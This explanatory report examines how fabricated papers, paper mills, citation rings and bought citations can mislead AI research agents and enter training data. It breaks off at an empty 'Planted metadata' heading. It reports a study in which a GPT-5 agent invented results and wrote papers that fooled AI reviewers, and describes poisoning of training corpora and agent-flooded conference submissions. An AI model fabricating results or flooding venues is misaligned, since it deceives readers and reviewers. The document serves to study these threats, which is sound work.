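# Fabricated scientific literature as a threat to AI research agents and training data

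## How scientific papers are recorded and how AI systems read them

Fabricated scientific literature consists of papers that report experiments nobody ran or data nobody collected, along with the false citations and invented authors that make such papers look genuine. It misleads human readers and now reaches AI systems too. Language models learn from scientific papers during training. Research agents, which are AI systems that plan searches, read sources and write cited reports with little human help, look papers up while they work. People use these tools partly because so many papers are published. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (Jiomekong, McGinty and colleagues, 2026) puts the output at 3 million new papers a year, on top of more than 200 million already in print.

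Several organisations handle a paper between its author and its readers, and each relies on the one before it. A fabricated paper can pass through all of them without anyone asking whether the research took place.

### From manuscript to retraction

Researchers who develop a statistical model for predicting antibiotic resistance from bacterial genomes may first post their paper on a preprint server, a public archive for papers that no journal has yet reviewed. They supply the whole record themselves, including the title, the author names and the text. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, volunteer experts look at each submission before it appears. According to arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators*, a typical day's work is ten papers in about ten minutes. Moderators check that a paper is scholarly and in the right subject area, and if it looks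 acceptable they do nothing and it goes online. The research institute Data & Society describes this filter as closer to "career review" than to peer review, because an experienced moderator in a small field could often tell at a glance whether a writer knew the literature. That judgment is less reliable now that a language model can imitate the writing of someone who knows the literature.

The authors then send the paper to a journal, whose editor asks a few researchers in the field to review it. Reviewers comment on the method and the argument, but they seldom see the raw data and almost never repeat the work. They therefore judge whether the study makes sense as described and assume that it took place. Reviewers may also be fake. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, now lists fake reviewers, citation manipulation and the use of paper mills as ways to compromise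 the process, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A paper mill is a business that produces fake or low-quality papers and sells places on the author list.

If the journal accepts the paper, the publisher registers a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the paper's web page. Most journals register through Crossref, a membership organisation of publishers, while DataCite does the same job for many datasets and repositories. The publisher supplies the title, date, journal and author names. Crossref also encourages it to add the reference list, the funders, an ORCID identifier for each researcher and a ROR code for each institution. Crossref leaves accuracy to the publisher and does not edit or correct these records itself, as it explains in *About the Metadata quality improvements category*.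 Amdekar (2024), writing from within Crossref, writes in *Scholarly Metadata as Trust Signals* that a DOI on its own "only indicates that the item exists".

Crossref's rules apply more to publishers than to papers. In its 2026 draft *Member Practices*, Crossref forbids members from operating as paper mills or selling authorship or references, and requires them to ensure that their authors are real people. If someone reports an invented author, Crossref passes the report to the publisher and expects it to investigate. A publisher with a pattern of fraud can lose its membership. Crossref enforces these rules after papers are registered, and usually only if someone complains.

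Next, search indexes add the paper, and their entry standards vary widely. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's biomedical index, is comparatively selective, but it selects whole journals. Once a journal is accepted, the library "does not review, evaluate, or judge the quality of individual articles", according to its *Disclaimer*. PubMed also includes preprints of research supported by the US National Institutes of Health, and some manuscripts from journals that never met its standards, because the research funder requires their deposit.

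OpenAlex, a free index, takes the opposite approach and admits all scholarly works. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, the index gathers records from Crossref, DataCite, PubMed and thousands of repositories, then uses software to merge duplicates and match author names to individual people. The librarian Aaron Tay counts more than 464 million works in it, including datasets and software, compared with around 90 million in the more selective Scopus. OpenAlex defends this openness by arguing that users can filter out poor work but cannot add work that the index lacks, and that no authoritative list of predatory journals exists. Tay notes that searches leave out about 192 million recently added records with poorer metadata by default. OpenAlex also offers filters for more trusted sources, but an agent that sets no filters can still get papers from predatory journals alongside sound ones.

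Two other indexes, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, crawl the web directly. Semantic Scholar draws on more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv and its own web crawler. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how software extracts the authors and bibliography from each PDF, then links each reference to a paper by approximate matching of titles and names. The paper says this extraction is difficult and subject to errors, and that staff make corrections when users write in. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* say that a PDF on an author's own website should normally appear in the index within several weeks, so a paper can reach Google Scholar without a journal, a moderator or a DOI. The guidelines also say that no human operator enters or corrects the references.

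Later papers may then cite the one on antibiotic resistance. Their authors write these citation records, and the indexes count them automatically. The count affects who sees the paper because it is an important part of Google Scholar's ranking. A highly ranked paper is easier to find and therefore to cite again, which is one reason people buy and sell citations.

The last possible event is retraction. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe it as a way to correct the literature and alert readers to unreliable findings, not to punish authors. The journal's editor normally decides, with help from the publisher. If the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an "expression of concern" instead. COPE says editors should publish notices as soon as they are confident that a paper is seriously flawed, but it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has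 exposed many problematic papers, told Retraction Watch that publication can take many months after the decision. Crossref requires a retracted paper's DOI to keep leading to a page, which must show the change of status.

Readers often miss or ignore retraction notices. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, which correctly flagged 392 as retracted. Of the 397, 212 (53%) were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of these works may have cited the papers to criticize them, but the study's attempt to determine how they used the papers failed its own quality control. The near-complete flagging suggests that missing labels in the index are not the main cause of continued citation.

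### Training and retrieval

An AI system may have read the antibiotic-resistance paper during training, or it may fetch it (retrieval) when somebody asks a question.

A language model first learns from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Scientific papers make up a sizeable part of the corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists 805 billion tokens of academic PDFs from 83.8 million documents. These make up 13.6% of the pretraining mix, and papers from arXiv add another 0.86%.

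Developers clean these collections mostly for legibility. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a scientific corpus built from sources that include PubMed and arXiv. After duplicates are removed, rule-based filters discard short files, text garbled in conversion and anything not in English. These filters would not remove a competent fabrication, which is long enough, legible and in English. Retraction notices also tend to get lost. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public training corpus of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly one in three of those he searched for. For 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

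Models trained on such text often fail to identify papers that journals have retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, without web access. Each model classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. The models raised only 28 false alarms from the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound articles. This low figure doesn't show that they can tell the two groups apart, because a model that answers "not retracted" to nearly everything will rarely raise a false alarm.

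Removing a paper from a trained model is hard because what the model learned from it is spread across weights that also encode everything else. Deleting the file from the corpus protects only models trained afterwards. Developers can retrain without the paper, at great expense, or try "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to cancel the effect of chosen training data. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers gave such methods a list containing only the poisoned samples, meaning data planted to alter the model's behaviour. The methods often failed to remove that behaviour. Unlike ordinary fake papers, the samples were designed to affect the model strongly. However, the researchers knew exactly which samples to remove, and nobody has such a list for the scientific literature.

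In retrieval, the system sends a query to an index or search engine, fetches documents and places their text in the model's prompt. A false paper does harm only when the search returns it, and an index can delete or flag it for every later search. Labels seem to help a great deal. In a test on European Union law, Gracia showed five models an original passage and its official correction side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, they picked the correction 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When each passage carried its date and a note of whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models picked correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. This was an easy version of the task, because the labels nearly gave the answer. In practice, agents depend on publishers to supply such labels, and *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) likewise says that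 retrieval systems in general can respond to a flawed paper only as well as its publisher has labelled it.

Removal from an index can also be slow. According to Google Scholar, updates to papers it already holds usually take six to nine months, and several years for papers on very large sites. Copies on preprint servers and personal websites may carry no notice.

Within weeks of going online, a new fake paper can mislead an agent that searches the literature, but a model cannot absorb it until its next round of training. After that, the effect is present wherever people use the model, even in conversations without a search. A retrieved falsehood usually comes with a citation that readers can follow, whereas one learned in training tends to appear as background knowledge with no source. A falsehood learned in training may also affect how an agent judges the papers it finds.

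### Where false papers come from

People often speak of "fake science" as one thing, but false papers have at least four origins, which call for different defences.

Much fabricated scientific literature is produced for sale. Paper mills' customers want a publication, usually to get a degree or a promotion, and neither they nor the mills care much whether anyone believes the results. The publisher MDPI, in *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), attributes 43% of the 2025 retractions it analysed to compromised peer review or paper mills. Retraction counts are a poor measure of how much fraud there is, because mills can go undetected for years and then account for hundreds of retractions at once.

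An author who uses AI carelessly may have done real research and then let a language model write parts of the paper without checking them. One common result is the hallucinated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, leftover chatbot remarks, or reminders to fill in the real numbers, as the blog Economist Writing Every Day reported. The ban applies whether or not the author meant to deceive, and the paper may still describe a real experiment.

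Some people publish deceptive studies to get others to accept the conclusions, for example so that doctors will trust a product or AI systems will repeat a claim. They need their papers to be noticed, whereas paper mills generally do well with dull, plausible results that draw no attention. A single paper may be enough if it addresses a narrow question where little other research exists to contradict it.

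Plenty of honest work is wrong, for example because samples are too small, instruments drift or code has bugs. These papers have real authors, laboratories and data, so checking their provenance (who did the work, where, when and under whose authority) will not reveal the errors. Such checks can help against paper mills and deliberate fraud, but readers need replication and criticism to catch honest errors.

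The categories are based on motive and conduct rather than tools, and they can overlap. Paper mills use language models too, and a deceiver could hire a paper mill.

### Fabricated, retracted and unreliable

A paper is *fabricated* if it reports work never done or data never collected, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It is *retracted* if the journal has published a notice withdrawing it. Here, a paper is *unreliable* if its conclusions would mislead a reader. COPE uses the word more broadly, for any findings that nobody has good reason to rely on, which includes every fabrication. The narrower sense is useful here because an agent has to ask separately whether the work happened and whether the conclusion is true.

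A fabricated paper is retracted only if somebody notices the fraud and an editor acts, and journals also retract papers for reasons other than fabrication. *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, in Science Editor, lists criteria that include plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research, and reviews whose conclusions rest on other papers that journals have since corrected or retracted. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to the training corpus, the notices cited falsified or fabricated data for 7%, a paper mill or manipulated peer review for 22%, and errors or unreliable results for 27%. Notices often give several reasons or vague ones, so the share of fabricated papers could be higher than 7%. Even so, the number of retracted papers in a corpus is not a measure of how many fake papers it contains.

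A retracted paper can also be right. If a journal retracts the second copy of a sound study because the authors published it twice, the result is still valid. Most unreliable papers are neither fabricated nor retracted, since journals do not retract every finding that later work fails to confirm.

The least obvious case is a fabricated paper whose conclusion is true. A paper mill that wants to avoid notice may well imitate an established result, and a fact-checker who compares the claim with the rest of the literature will then find agreement. But the paper still inflates the number of apparent confirmations. If two real trials and six invented ones all report that a drug works, a research agent that summarises them will describe eight independent confirmations instead of two, and will express far more confidence than the evidence justifies.

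## How paper mills make and place fake papers

A paper mill's customers need to publish in journals that their university or hospital recognizes, so the mill has to produce manuscripts cheaply and get them into those journals. Both steps leave evidence that researchers have used to estimate how large the trade is and how fast it is growing.

### From template to journal

Mills appear to write many papers from templates, keeping the sentences much the same and swapping in a different gene, molecule or disease. Molecular cancer research suits this method because its data are simple to fake and few people are available to review it, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). For other manuscripts, the mill imitates or plagiarises a real article.

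The mill then sells places on the author list. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 adverts posted between 2020 and 2026 by seven businesses in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Three advertised on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. The Latvian site had a searchable table of 178 article topics, with up to eight author places for each and a button marked "BUY". Some businesses also sold authorship of textbooks and places on patents.

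The adverts contain 51,812 dated prices. The median price of a first-author place on an article was $788, and prices ranged from $57 to $5,631. The median was $676 for second place and $420 for fifth. A mill that sold five places at the median prices would take in about $3,000 for one paper. These are asking prices, and nobody knows what customers paid. The sample is also heavily skewed toward the Russian business, which accounts for about half of the article places on offer.

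Customers pay for a journal's standing in the indexes. Of the 18,710 adverts, 12,012 mention Scopus, an index many universities use to decide which publications count. Adverts that name a publisher most often name Elsevier, the engineering society IEEE or Springer Nature. An advert naming a publisher doesn't prove the publisher was involved, because the paper often appears elsewhere, and mills are known to change the advertised text so that nobody can trace the finished article. When the Russian business noticed that researchers were watching its site, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles taken from published papers. The researchers could exclude them because each had a price of zero and a broken purchase button.

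A mill that promises publication needs someone who can get its papers accepted, such as a broker who connects it with journals, or an editor or reviewer who lets the papers through. *BuyTheBy* cites a 2024 investigation of a mill that had offered one editor $3,000 for every paper accepted. At median prices, the income from five author places would only cover the bribe, so the mill must have charged more.

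In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such cooperation in public records. They combined data from the indexes Web of Science, Scopus, MEDLINE and OpenAlex with 47,387 retraction records and comments on 105,325 articles from PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published papers. They also merged several experts' lists of suspected mill papers into a collection of 32,786.

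Their most detailed analysis concerns *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each article. It had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. For each of its 18,329 editors, the researchers calculated how many retractions to expect by chance, given how many articles the editor had accepted each year and the retraction rate among that year's articles. They then adjusted the results for testing thousands of editors at once. Twenty-two editors had accepted significantly more retracted articles than expected, and 33 had accepted significantly more articles that drew PubPeer comments.

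The two groups overlap, and the researchers flagged 45 editors in all, or 0.25% of the total. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted articles. Twenty-five of them had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One cluster of editors, working in four countries between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles this cluster accepted, and the retraction notices give nearly identical accounts of problems with authorship, competing interests and peer review.

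The statistics can't show that any particular editor took money. An honest editor could also collect retractions by being careless or by working in a field that mills favour. The researchers had enough data to check the effect of field only in cell biology, where their conclusion held. Investigations may also exaggerate how concentrated retractions are among a few editors, because a publisher that suspects one editor has good reason to examine that editor's other papers first. But this would not explain why the editors in the cluster kept choosing one another.

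*PLOS ONE* was easy to study because it publishes its editors' names. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, said in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025) that the same problems affect journals across the industry and that PLOS has since tightened its checks on papers, authors and editors. Richardson and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten journals from the publisher Hindawi, where they flagged 53 editors for accepting too many papers that were later retracted. Most journals do not name the handling editor, so outsiders cannot run this test on them.

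Reused images offer a way to study how paper mills produce fake papers. When the same picture appears in two papers as the result of two different experiments, at least one of the papers is wrong about where it came from. The researchers used PubPeer reports of such duplication to link every pair of papers that shared an image. After they removed small groups, 2,213 papers remained, joined by 4,188 links into 20 separate networks, the largest with 622 papers.

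The researchers then used an algorithm to divide these networks into tightly linked clusters. In nearly every cluster, the papers had come out around the same time, from a small number of publishers. This pattern fits a mill that uses a fixed bank of images to make a batch of papers, then places the whole batch through a contact at one journal. Papers by independent authors who each stole a picture would probably be more scattered. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers.

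### Moving to another journal

An index can drop a journal that publishes too much bad work. Customers whose employers count only indexed journals then have no reason to pay for a place in that journal, so a broker has to find another indexed one.

Richardson and colleagues followed this process at the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a business whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. Using Internet Archive copies of the site, they found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024 and that 188 different journals had appeared on it. Scopus later dropped 13 (33.3%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals on the 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals. After Scopus removed one group of journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA took them all off its site in May 2021 and then added new ones.

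The researchers suspect that 17 of the listed journals were "hijacked", meaning that a fraudulent business had taken control of a once-legitimate journal. Some articles had nothing to do with the journal they appeared in, such as a paper about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care. In the five journals the researchers examined fully, 34.0% to 98.7% of the articles were outside the journal's stated subject.

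Removing a journal from Scopus cuts off future sales, but an open index such as OpenAlex can still supply its old papers to a research agent. Scopus and Web of Science also each drop only around a hundred journals a year, while about ten times as many publish suspected mill papers.

### How many papers come from mills

The number of suspected mill papers has been doubling every 1.5 years, according to Richardson and colleagues, compared with every 15 years for the scientific literature as a whole. If both rates continued for six years, suspected mill papers would multiply sixteenfold while the literature grew by about a third. Retracted papers have been doubling every 3.3 years and papers with PubPeer comments every 3.6 years, so correction is falling further behind the growth in suspected mill papers. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers the researchers could find in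 OpenAlex, and the researchers estimate that only about a quarter will ever be retracted.

The trend is based on papers published up to 2020, so the rapid growth began before chatbots could write a manuscript. Because it counts only detected fakes, better detection could make the growth look steeper than it was, as the researchers acknowledge. Most experts believe that the great majority of mill papers remain undetected, so the total is probably much larger than the list.

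Mill papers are also unevenly spread across subjects. The same researchers compared six neighbouring areas of RNA biology and found that correction rates were similar in all of them, between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers. Retraction rates, however, were about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 but peaked at around 4% for long non-coding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. An AI system that summarises either of the last two subjects is much more likely to encounter fabricated work than the average for all of biology would suggest.

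Scancar and colleagues tried to find mill papers that nobody had reported. They trained BERT, a fairly small language model well suited to sorting text, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database labels as paper-mill products. For comparison, they used 2,202 papers they presumed genuine. Most of these came from Sweden, Finland, Norway and Taiwan or from four prestigious journals, because such papers seemed least likely to include hidden fakes. The model scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores.

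On papers held back from training, the classifier correctly identified 87% of the mill papers and 96% of the presumed genuine ones. On a second set, which included 3,094 papers that image experts had identified as suspect, the figures were 87% and 99%. The classifier then flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the share exceeded 10% in 2022.

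A flagged paper has a title and abstract that resemble those of retracted mill papers. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the flagged papers would be false alarms. A genuine paper might resemble mill papers because a mill copied it, or because its authors had read mill papers and picked up their phrasing. The training labels are also uncertain, because publishers investigate fraud differently and their retraction notices give varying amounts of evidence.

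The classifier could also have learned to recognise features of ordinary Chinese scientific English, because Chinese authors wrote many of the mill papers but only 5% of the genuine papers used in training. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. The researchers are somewhat reassured by the low number of false alarms and by the fact that 90% of the mill papers the classifier missed had Chinese first authors. But the genuine papers in the tests came from the same kinds of source as those in training, so they included few ordinary Chinese papers, and the false-alarm rate for such papers is unknown.

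The classifier has some independent support. It flagged about 72% of 873 cancer papers in which earlier researchers had found errors in the cell lines or genetic sequences, although it used only titles and abstracts. Three journals now use it to screen submissions, but they never reject a paper because of a flag alone. They also do not tell authors about flags, so that mills cannot use them to adjust their templates.

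### The older fingerprints

Before researchers trained classifiers, they caught many mill papers through careless mistakes. The best known is the "tortured phrase". A mill copies text from a published paper and runs it through software that replaces words with synonyms, so that a plagiarism checker will not find a match. The software also replaces technical terms because it does not recognise them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) gives examples such as "invulnerable framework" for "immune system", "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise" and "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a common method in machine learning. Poor English does not explain these phrases, because scientists who are not native speakers still know the names of their own methods.

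A tool called the Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for these phrases, and a person then checks each result, because articles about tortured phrases also contain them. When Besançon looked at the results for IEEE, the screener had found tortured phrases in 6,583 of its papers. IEEE told Retraction Watch that it believes its checks identify almost all submissions that fall below its standards, but that is hard to reconcile with thousands of published papers containing nonsense that a simple word search can find.

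Wrong reagents are a second sign of a paper mill. Many experiments in cancer biology use a short genetic sequence designed to match one gene. If the sequence printed in the paper matches a different gene, the experiment cannot have worked as described. Mills also name cell lines that other laboratories have shown to be misidentified. Honest laboratories make both mistakes, so one error proves little, but the same unusual error in dozens of papers suggests a common source.

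Paper mills also reuse images. When they alter an image to hide the copying, they often rotate or crop it, but software can now find many of these matches.

Text written by a language model has almost none of the odd wording that synonym software leaves behind. The model uses the normal technical terms and can write new sentences that a plagiarism checker will not match to any source, so the mill no longer needs that software. It can also vary the stock sentences that classifiers learn to recognise. The number of cancer papers flagged by Scancar and colleagues stopped rising after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. They suggest that mills may have moved to new templates, that publishers may have become better at stopping fakes, or that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

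Errors in reagents should remain a useful sign of fabrication for longer, because better prose does not correct a wrong genetic sequence. Reused images are a more vulnerable sign, since a mill that can generate a new picture does not need to reuse an old one. AI text has introduced its own traces, such as the button label "regenerate response" pasted into a published article, but proofreading can remove them. A chatbot's style is not good evidence of fraud because, as Besançon points out, many honest researchers use language models to improve their English.

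### Fake papers written by agents

Paper mills' customers could now produce manuscripts themselves with cheap AI tools, but Reese Richardson, lead author of the price study, sees no sign that demand for mills has fallen, according to Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* (2026). He argues that jobs and funding are still scarce and that people who buy papers rarely face consequences. Mills also offer cooperative editors, a large part of what they sell, which a chatbot cannot supply.

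AI could make that editor less important if journals gave the reviewing to AI as well. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested what might happen by building an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5 that invented results for topics in AI research and wrote complete papers without running any experiments. The agent produced several sets of papers, each using a different tactic to look convincing, such as reporting exceptionally large improvements or adding elaborate statistics. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers and gave each an overall score.

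To decide what score counted as acceptance, the researchers had the same three models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They set one threshold so that the models would accept about the same share of papers as the conference did, 31.7%. They set a second, slightly lower threshold at the score above which the human reviewers were at least as likely to accept a paper as to reject it.

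| Papers written by the agent | Accepted at the stricter threshold | Accepted at the lower threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Flawed mathematical proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
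| All of these together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter threshold, every set did at least as well as real submissions. When o3, one of the reviewers, raised an integrity concern about a paper, it still scored the paper high enough for acceptance in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the set. The figures for o4-mini were higher, from 50% to 100%, but it raised so few concerns that these percentages are based on only a handful of papers.

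Jiang and colleagues then asked the models directly whether papers were fabricated, using 50 real submissions and 50 fakes, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67% across the three models and two versions of the instructions. The best result came from o3, which caught 82% of the fakes but also flagged 45% of the real papers as fabricated. Adding a fabrication check to the normal review raised the share of papers with a warning from 57% to 86%, but the scores evidently did not reflect these warnings, because acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%.

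Reviewing was harder in this experiment than in real peer review. No human took part, and the models could not search the literature, run code or ask for data. The agent that wrote the papers also used a newer model than any of the reviewers. All the models date from 2025, so the percentages do not reliably indicate how current models would perform. But even a better model would have the same difficulty if it saw only the manuscript, because an invented table of plausible numbers may contain no errors that a reader could find.

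Fake papers could also do damage without being accepted. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* that someone could use AI agents to flood a conference with poor papers to improve the chances of a few better ones. The tactic would rely on large AI conferences accepting a fairly constant share of submissions, so more submissions mean more acceptances. NeurIPS, for instance, accepted an average of 25.5% between 2021 and 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, even as submissions rose steeply.

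Suppose a conference always accepts a share α of its submissions. If humans submit N_h papers and agents submit another N_a, all of which reviewers reject, the acceptance rate for human papers is α × (1 + N_a/N_h). For example, if α is 25% and humans submit 10,000 papers, 2,000 agent papers would raise the number of accepted papers from 2,500 to 3,000. All of the accepted papers would be by humans, so the human acceptance rate would rise to 30%.

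The attack would be cheap. Shan and colleagues cite estimates of $15 per generated paper for one system and $2.33 for another, while volunteer reviewers would lose thousands of hours. In a test, they found that an agent could produce and submit a paper without help, and they withdrew the single submission.

The scheme looks like an inefficient way to get papers accepted, though. In the example above, an attacker with 20 papers of their own would gain one extra acceptance on average, and the other 499 places would go to strangers. At $15 each, the 2,000 worthless submissions would cost $30,000. The scheme also depends on the organisers still accepting a quarter of all submissions after noticing the worthless ones, and they could refuse to. Wasted reviewing time is a more convincing danger, because any large number of junk submissions would cause it, whatever the sender wanted.

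Shan and colleagues describe a possible threat, not a documented case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and similarly distinguished observations from predictions. There is good evidence that AI has increased the production of papers, that conferences use AI in reviewing, and that authors can manipulate AI reviewers. There is much less evidence about how authors adapt once a conference introduces new rules. Wang, Li and colleagues also warn against treating a demonstration that AI can do something as evidence that people are doing it widely.

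### What screening and submission limits have achieved

Publishers have begun to screen manuscripts together, partly because a mill may send the same paper to several journals at once. Their main system is the STM Integrity Hub, which a publishers' trade association launched in 2022. It combines 15 tools for finding suspect papers. More than 35 publishers use it to check about 125,000 papers a month, and it flags an estimated 1,000 of them, according to Times Higher Education's *'Unseen' efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026).

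The hub flags about 1,000 suspect papers a month, or 0.8% of those it screens. Scancar and colleagues note that estimates of the share of submissions that come from mills range from 2% to 46% across journals. Even at 2%, the participating publishers would receive about 2,500 mill papers a month, and the hub would be detecting fewer than half of them. This comparison is rough, because the estimates come from other journals and some of the 1,000 suspect papers may be honest. The figures also come from a report that the trade association itself commissioned.

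When a journal that uses shared screening rejects a fake paper, the mill can send it to one of the thousands of publishers that do not take part. These publishers are often smaller and have fewer staff to investigate, whereas Springer Nature has 55 people in its research integrity team. Shared screening may therefore protect participating journals better than it protects a research agent that searches all journals.

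On preprint servers, the problem is that moderators have only minutes for each paper. ArXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and moderators. Since October 1, 2026, it has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators previously restricted only people who submitted far more than anyone could reasonably write, but AI tools have made it unclear how much one person can reasonably write.

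Submissions rose again the next month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can get around it by taking turns.

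The limit also does little to hinder paper mills. It restrains one person who posts ten papers a month, whether those papers are genuine or fake, but a mill with a hundred customers could have each of them submit one fake paper under their own name without reaching the limit.

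## Citation rings, bought citations and planted metadata

Citations raise a paper in Google Scholar's results and help its authors get hired and promoted. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities and got 574 replies. Most respondents said they consider citation counts when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those got the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% of the academics replied, so the exact percentages mean little, but the incentive to inflate citation counts is clear.

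### Rings

In a citation ring, authors or journals cite one another by arrangement. One person can also create a ring alone. Ibrahim and colleagues invented a researcher at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news under that name, which cited only one another. The preprint servers Authorea and OSF accepted the articles after two days, and the networking site ResearchGate accepted them instantly. Only arXiv blocked the invented researcher, because it required an email address from a credible institution or an endorsement from another user.

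Google Scholar credited the invented researcher with 380 citations, some to papers that did not exist, and listed the profile as the 36th most cited in the field of fake news. Authorea deleted the articles two weeks after they appeared, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations, so a ring's inflated counts can remain after the evidence for it is gone. The team also studied five real authors with highly irregular citation records and found that 32% of the articles citing them had disappeared from their host servers.

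Rings among real researchers can also draw in authors who never agreed to take part. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations about a computer scientist who published more than 440 articles in ten years and had over 23,000 citations by 2025. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, examined the editors' names that some publishers print with each article and concluded that the computer scientist and his co-authors passed reviewing assignments among themselves, then insisted that the authors under review cite the group's work. He denies any coordination or pressure.

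### Bought citations

Citation sellers insert references to a customer's work into papers they control or can influence. Ibrahim and colleagues, posing as their invented researcher, contacted a website offering an "H-index & Citations Booster" service. They bought 50 citations for $300; 100 would have cost $500.

The citations came in five papers, four after 33 days and the fifth after 40. The first four appeared consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, although they discussed the politics of fake news. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the main text, and the other three left 69%, 73% and 90% of theirs uncited. The papers also cited other authors in bulk, including one who received 18 identical citations from all five, so the seller was probably filling several orders at once.

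*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examines the sellers of citations. The study began after one of the researchers found a nonsensical paper online that falsely listed them as an author. That paper led the team to five ResearchGate accounts with invented owners, which had uploaded 2,988 papers. About 1,000 of these seemed to exist to boost other people's citations, while the rest made the accounts look credible.

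The researchers searched ResearchGate for papers with identical reference lists, which independent authors should almost never produce, and found 240 groups of them. One author got 22 of 27 citations (81%) from these groups, and another got 224 of 436 (51%). The same search found 309 groups among almost 35,000 physics papers, or about 9 per 1,000 papers, compared with 80 per 1,000 on ResearchGate. However, the researchers collected only about a quarter of the references on ResearchGate, so some lists that looked identical may differ in the references they missed. Authors who benefit from these citations may not have bought them, because sellers can cite other people to hide who paid.

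Citation sellers need papers to carry the citations, and language models make those papers cheap to produce. *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, in The Scientist, reports that the data scientist Elle O'Brien checked who had cited her work and found a rewritten version of a preprint she had co-authored. It came from a citation mill that used language models to rephrase real preprints.

Some brokers sell citations by running a ring. For Better Science's *The citation payola* (2025) quotes an account in which customers put their papers into a pool and the broker tells each customer which papers to cite. In return, the broker promises a certain number of citations, such as 30 over the next year. Customers need never cite the people who cite them, so the exchange is hard to detect by looking at any one pair of authors.

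### Planted metadata

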